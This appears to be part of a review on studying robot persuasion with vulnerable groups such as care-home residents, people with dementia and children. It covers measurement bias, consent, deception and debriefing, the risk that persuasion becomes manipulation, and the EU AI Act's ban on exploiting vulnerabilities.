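Questionnaires are tiring, and Hammer and colleagues designed theirs more carefully than most. They kept the questions short, printed each on its own page and used fewer answer options where they could. Residents still had to give 48 ratings, and those who stopped early did so because it was too tiring, so the results describe the ten residents with the most stamina. Two participants could no longer open a window or go for a walk, so they found it hard to compare ways of suggesting these activities, and people with poor hearing missed some of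 what the robot said. These problems add noise, which can hide a real difference between wordings.

People with dementia may have forgotten the robot by the time researchers question them. Both care-home studies in section 8 left them out. Trials that include them often use scales that rely on a carer's account of the patient's symptoms. In the trials Kim and Jeon reviewed, staff knew which patients had the robot. Carers who hope the robot helps may notice calm days more than bad ones, which could produce a false positive.

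Young children can understand a question differently from how the researcher meant it. Most of the children and teenagers who met Robovie said that it had feelings, but most also said that people could sell it (section 1). A researcher who had asked only about feelings might have concluded that they saw the robot as a person. The selective trust task (section 8) avoids some of this problem because the child has to act on a belief instead of describing it.

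People may also be more prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the question, if they depend on the researchers or on someone the researchers know. Hammer and colleagues recruited residents with the help of the head of their home, so the residents' high ratings may partly reflect politeness to visitors.

Acquiescence can cause both kinds of error. If everyone gives high ratings to every version of a robot, a real difference between versions won't show in the ratings. If some people agree with everything and others don't, unrelated scales appear to be related. For example, if this tendency accounts for a quarter of the variance in each of two scales, they will correlate at about 0.25 even if they have nothing else in common. This could explain some of the links in the reminder study (section 8). Including some questions where "yes" is the unfavourable answer helps to detect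 the problem.

### Carers, small groups and changing health

Other people are usually involved when a vulnerable person uses a robot. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (Hofstede, Askari and colleagues, 2025) describes the Guardian project, which placed robots in older adults' homes in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Carers used an app to set reminders and suggest activities, and the robot spoke them aloud. The older adults replied on a tablet, and their carers could see the replies, including whether they had eaten or taken their medicine.

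This is a sensible way to organise care, but it complicates research on persuasion. Someone who eats lunch after the robot's reminder may be complying with the robot, or with a daughter who will see the answer. If a plain message from the daughter would have worked as well, crediting the robot would be a false positive. A carer's help can also hide an effect. If carers in the comparison group remind people more often to make up for the lack of a robot, the robot may seem to have no effect. A fair test therefore needs a group that receives the same reminders from the same carer through a screen or a telephone.

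Vulnerable groups also tend to be small and varied, as in the retirement home. Suppose a technique adds the same number of exercise repetitions for students and patients, but patients differ twice as much from one another. If detecting the effect with 80% power takes about 64 students per group, it takes about 250 patients. A team that used the student sample size for patients would probably miss the effect.

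Health can also change during a study. In the health-clinic study with Pepper (section 8), the robot gave patients feedback on their diet, exercise, drinking and smoking. People often visit a clinic when they feel ill, so they may be more active later because they have recovered. Because the study had no comparison group, that increase would look like an effect of the robot.

A randomised crossover trial in older people's homes dealt with this better. Each person spent one period with the robot and one without, in random order, so a general decline in health did not favour either condition. Changes in health still add noise, because one participant may fall ill during the robot period and another during the period without it. In a small sample, this noise could hide a real improvement in medicine-taking.

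### Consent from people who may not be able to give it

To give informed consent, a person must understand what will happen and agree freely. If someone cannot do this, the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to obtain consent from a legally authorised representative. If the person can still express a view, researchers must also seek their assent, meaning their own agreement to take part, and should respect a refusal. The research must also be likely to benefit the person or involve only minimal risk and burden. Most persuasion experiments offer participants no benefit, so they can include people who cannot consent only if the risk and burden are minimal.

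The Declaration also tells researchers to be especially careful with anyone in a dependent relationship, and to have an independent person ask for consent. This applies to robot studies in care. The Guardian project recruited participants through its partners' care networks. This is a practical way to find frail people, but it can make refusal awkward, because a resident may worry that saying no will annoy the staff. An independent recruiter can reduce that worry, and so can offering an equally attractive activity to those who decline.

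Many robot experiments fall outside medical research and its rules. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority decided that *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), a study of rude and polite robots, did not need ethical review under Swedish law. The researchers still took precautions. Participants only watched a robot being rude to a researcher, and those who preferred not to take part could do a different course assignment. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) urges all researchers in the field to pay attention to ethics-board approval, consent, privacy, deception and debriefing.

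Robot obedience studies show that a formal right to leave can be weak protection. The Manitoba researchers reminded participants three times that they were free to go (section 2). Many participants brought this up when they argued with the robot, but then carried on. These were healthy adults who remembered their rights and could argue for them. A person with dementia might forget that they are allowed to leave, or take the first "Please continue" as an instruction from their care home. Repeated prods are therefore a poor method for this group, even if the task is harmless. Cormier and colleagues discussed the ethical challenges of robot obedience studies and proposed initial guidelines for later ones.

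### Deception that a debriefing may not undo

Participants in a Wizard of Oz study can't give fully informed consent, because knowing about the hidden operator would spoil the test. Researchers usually make up for this by explaining the deception afterwards, as the Swedish team did.

Researchers do not always debrief participants. Milgram insisted that he had debriefed everyone, but *Human participants in AI research* (2023) reports that, according to the study's records, he did not tell some participants that the learner was unharmed. He did this partly to keep later participants from hearing about the deception. Some participants recalled long periods of distress at the thought that they might have killed someone.

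Debriefing also works only if people can follow an explanation and remember it. A person with memory loss may forget that a stranger was choosing the robot's words but still feel that it listened to them kindly. Young children may not understand the explanation at all.

Deception can happen even when nobody intends it. The robot in the retirement home could not understand speech. One resident objected at first that it was a machine and couldn't be talked to, but after a few minutes almost all the residents were talking to it as if it understood. When it happened to move its head after they had spoken, some tried to work out what the movement meant. Researchers can tell participants in advance that a robot doesn't understand them, but the residents' behaviour suggests that researchers would have to repeat this during the session.

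### Stronger persuasion is also stronger manipulation

In most of the experiments in the earlier sections, a larger effect counts as a better result. This is less clear with vulnerable people, because a technique that gets a reluctant patient to exercise may also get that patient to buy something useless. Xu and colleagues describe a delicate boundary between support and coercion in persuasion by robots. They cite the persuasive-technology researcher B. J. Fogg, who argued that raising a technology's "social volume" increases both the possible gains and the possible losses.

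They are most concerned about robots that stress health risks, give negative feedback or compare people with others. Repeated or prolonged use of these strategies may cause guilt, demoralisation or a sense of being patronised. Nearly all the robots they reviewed were polite and encouraging, so their warning is based more on research with other technologies than on observed harm from robots. They also suggest studying fear appeals and punishment, which work in some settings, such as helping smokers to quit. Researchers can heed the warning and still study these strategies if they measure harm as carefully as compliance. Xu and colleagues ask for such measurements, including of reactance (section 7).

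Small studies can easily miss harm. If a robot distresses none of ten residents, the true rate of distress could still be as high as 26% (95% upper limit). With 30 people, the limit is about 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a study needs about 300 people and no cases of distress. A typical robot study that reports "no adverse effects" therefore shows little more than that severe reactions are not very common.

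### The cost of leaving people out

Testing robots only on healthy adults would protect vulnerable people from the risks of research but expose them to products that nobody has tested on people like them. A robot may speak too quickly for someone with a hearing aid, and its friendly reminder may frighten someone who doesn't remember why the robot is there. If researchers discover such problems only after a care home has bought the robot, residents bear the risk without the oversight and the right to withdraw that a study would have given them.

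The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki warns that when vulnerable people have distinctive health needs, excluding them from research can perpetuate or worsen their disadvantages. It requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion, but still limits research with especially vulnerable people to work that answers their needs and from which they stand to benefit. The World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* also lists community engagement among the changes.

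Testing whether a robot's reminders help people with mild dementia to drink enough is easier to justify than testing whether a robot can talk them into a pointless task. The reminders address a need that students don't have, while researchers who want to learn how strong a robot's authority is can study other adults instead. Techniques that might help but might also be misused, such as appeals to guilt, are harder to judge. Researchers could try these first on people who can easily object, and then offer patients only the mildest version that worked.

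### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities in a way that distorts people's behaviour and harms them. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* reproduce the text and explain how the Commission interprets it, but they do not bind courts. The ban covers a system only if all four conditions in the table hold at once, with a plausible causal link between them.

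| Condition in Article 5(1)(b) | What it means for a persuasive robot |
|---|---|
| Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The robot must count as an AI system; one that only plays recorded lines, or that a hidden person controls, might not |
| The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | The robot takes advantage of, for example, a resident's memory loss; selling robots to older people is not enough |
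| The objective or the effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour | The robot has a substantial influence on what the person does; nobody needs to have intended it |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on the user or on someone else |

The Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques, Article 5(1)(a), requires that the technique appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission points out that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not require this, because these people's vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. This makes the third condition easier to meet. Comparing the robot with and without the technique (section 1) could provide evidence that the condition is met.

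Whether the ban applies to a robot is likely to depend mainly on harm. The Commission's examples of banned systems include a robot that forces older people into activities against their free choice, seriously damaging their mental health, and a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. But it treats assistive robots that help older people in daily life as outside the ban. A robot that uses social proof to get a resident to drink a glass of water would almost certainly fall outside it too, even if the robot exaggerated how many others had drunk. A robot that talked people with failing memories into buying supplements they didn't need, month after month, would be much closer to being banned, since the Commission counts a significant loss of savings as harm.

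Guilt and patronisation fall in between. One embarrassing remark is too minor to count as significant harm, but the Commission says that psychological harm can build up over time, and that harm most adults can tolerate may be significant for a child or an older person. It recommends a precautionary approach where the evidence is uncertain. For most robots the evidence is very uncertain, because few studies have lasted more than one session.

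The Act's list of vulnerabilities is narrower than the one researchers use. It defines disability as long-term impairment, so a patient with a short illness may not be covered. The Commission says loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation, although exploiting it could still breach the ban on manipulative techniques. The list also leaves out dependence on a carer, but according to an article from Oxford University Press (2024), the Act links vulnerability to dependency elsewhere, for people who rely on public benefits or on decisions by migration authorities.

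The European Commission's *Recital 29* page explains what lawmakers meant by the ban, and the Commission's guidelines draw two exceptions from the recital. The ban does not affect lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards and has the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative, and ordinary advertising is not exploitative in itself. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* argues that the wording of Article 5(1)(b) leaves serious doubts about whether it is clear and enforceable. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it mostly concerns robots on sale or in service. Experiments depend on ethics review, where one is required, and on the researchers' own judgement.

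### Designs that help

Co-design means involving future users in deciding what a system should do. In the Guardian project, potential users helped to define the robot's requirements, and the team then tested successive versions for three years. After trying an early version, users asked for a way to mute the robot, which is a simple protection against unwanted persuasion. The final field study involved 90 people, mostly in groups of three made up of an older adult, a family carer or friend, and a professional carer. Researchers interviewed them at the beginning, middle and end of trials lasting two to six weeks. Dignity emerged as a theme in these interviews, although it was not among the four themes the team started with.

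Hofstede and colleagues studied user experience, so their interviews don't show whether the reminders changed anyone's behavior. People who helped design a robot may also judge it favorably. A team could use co-design with patients and therapists to choose a technique, its wording and the signs of distress to watch for, then test the result on people who had no part in designing it.

Repeated sessions help to separate a robot's influence from the effects of novelty, a bad night's sleep or a change of medicine. Yet 14 of the 18 laboratory studies and 11 of the 20 field studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed consisted of a single interaction. With small and varied groups, researchers can test each person with and without the robot's persuasive technique, in random order, on both good and bad days. This removes fixed differences between people from the comparison, although a persuasive message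 may still affect people on days without the technique. Measuring each person's health for a few days before the robot arrives would also show whether it was already improving or getting worse.

Behavioural measures suit people who can't fill in a questionnaire. Researchers can weigh a water jug, count repetitions or check a pill dispenser. Of the 39 studies, 13 used sensors and 12 coded behaviour from video. Hammer and colleagues recommend finding out which of the robot's suggestions people carry out, and choosing suggestions that each person can follow. However, Xu and colleagues warn that a robot that records people at home for months may be intrusive and threaten their privacy and autonomy. They suggest combining several measures so that a study doesn't depend on constant recording.

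Researchers should set stopping rules before the study begins, both for single sessions and for the whole study. A session could end if the participant cries, becomes agitated, turns away or asks to leave, and the robot should then say goodbye rather than encourage them to stay. The robot in the retirement home could do this because the team had built in a way to skip to the farewell. Someone who knows the participant should help list these signs, since a stranger may mistake distress for tiredness. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to consider changing or stopping a study if the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits.

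People who stop early should stay in the analysis. Leaving them out excludes the people the robot tired or upset most, much as the exclusion rule in Goslar removed the most willing people (section 3). If a third of residents ask a robot to go away and it gets 90% of the rest to exercise, it has persuaded about 60% of all residents.
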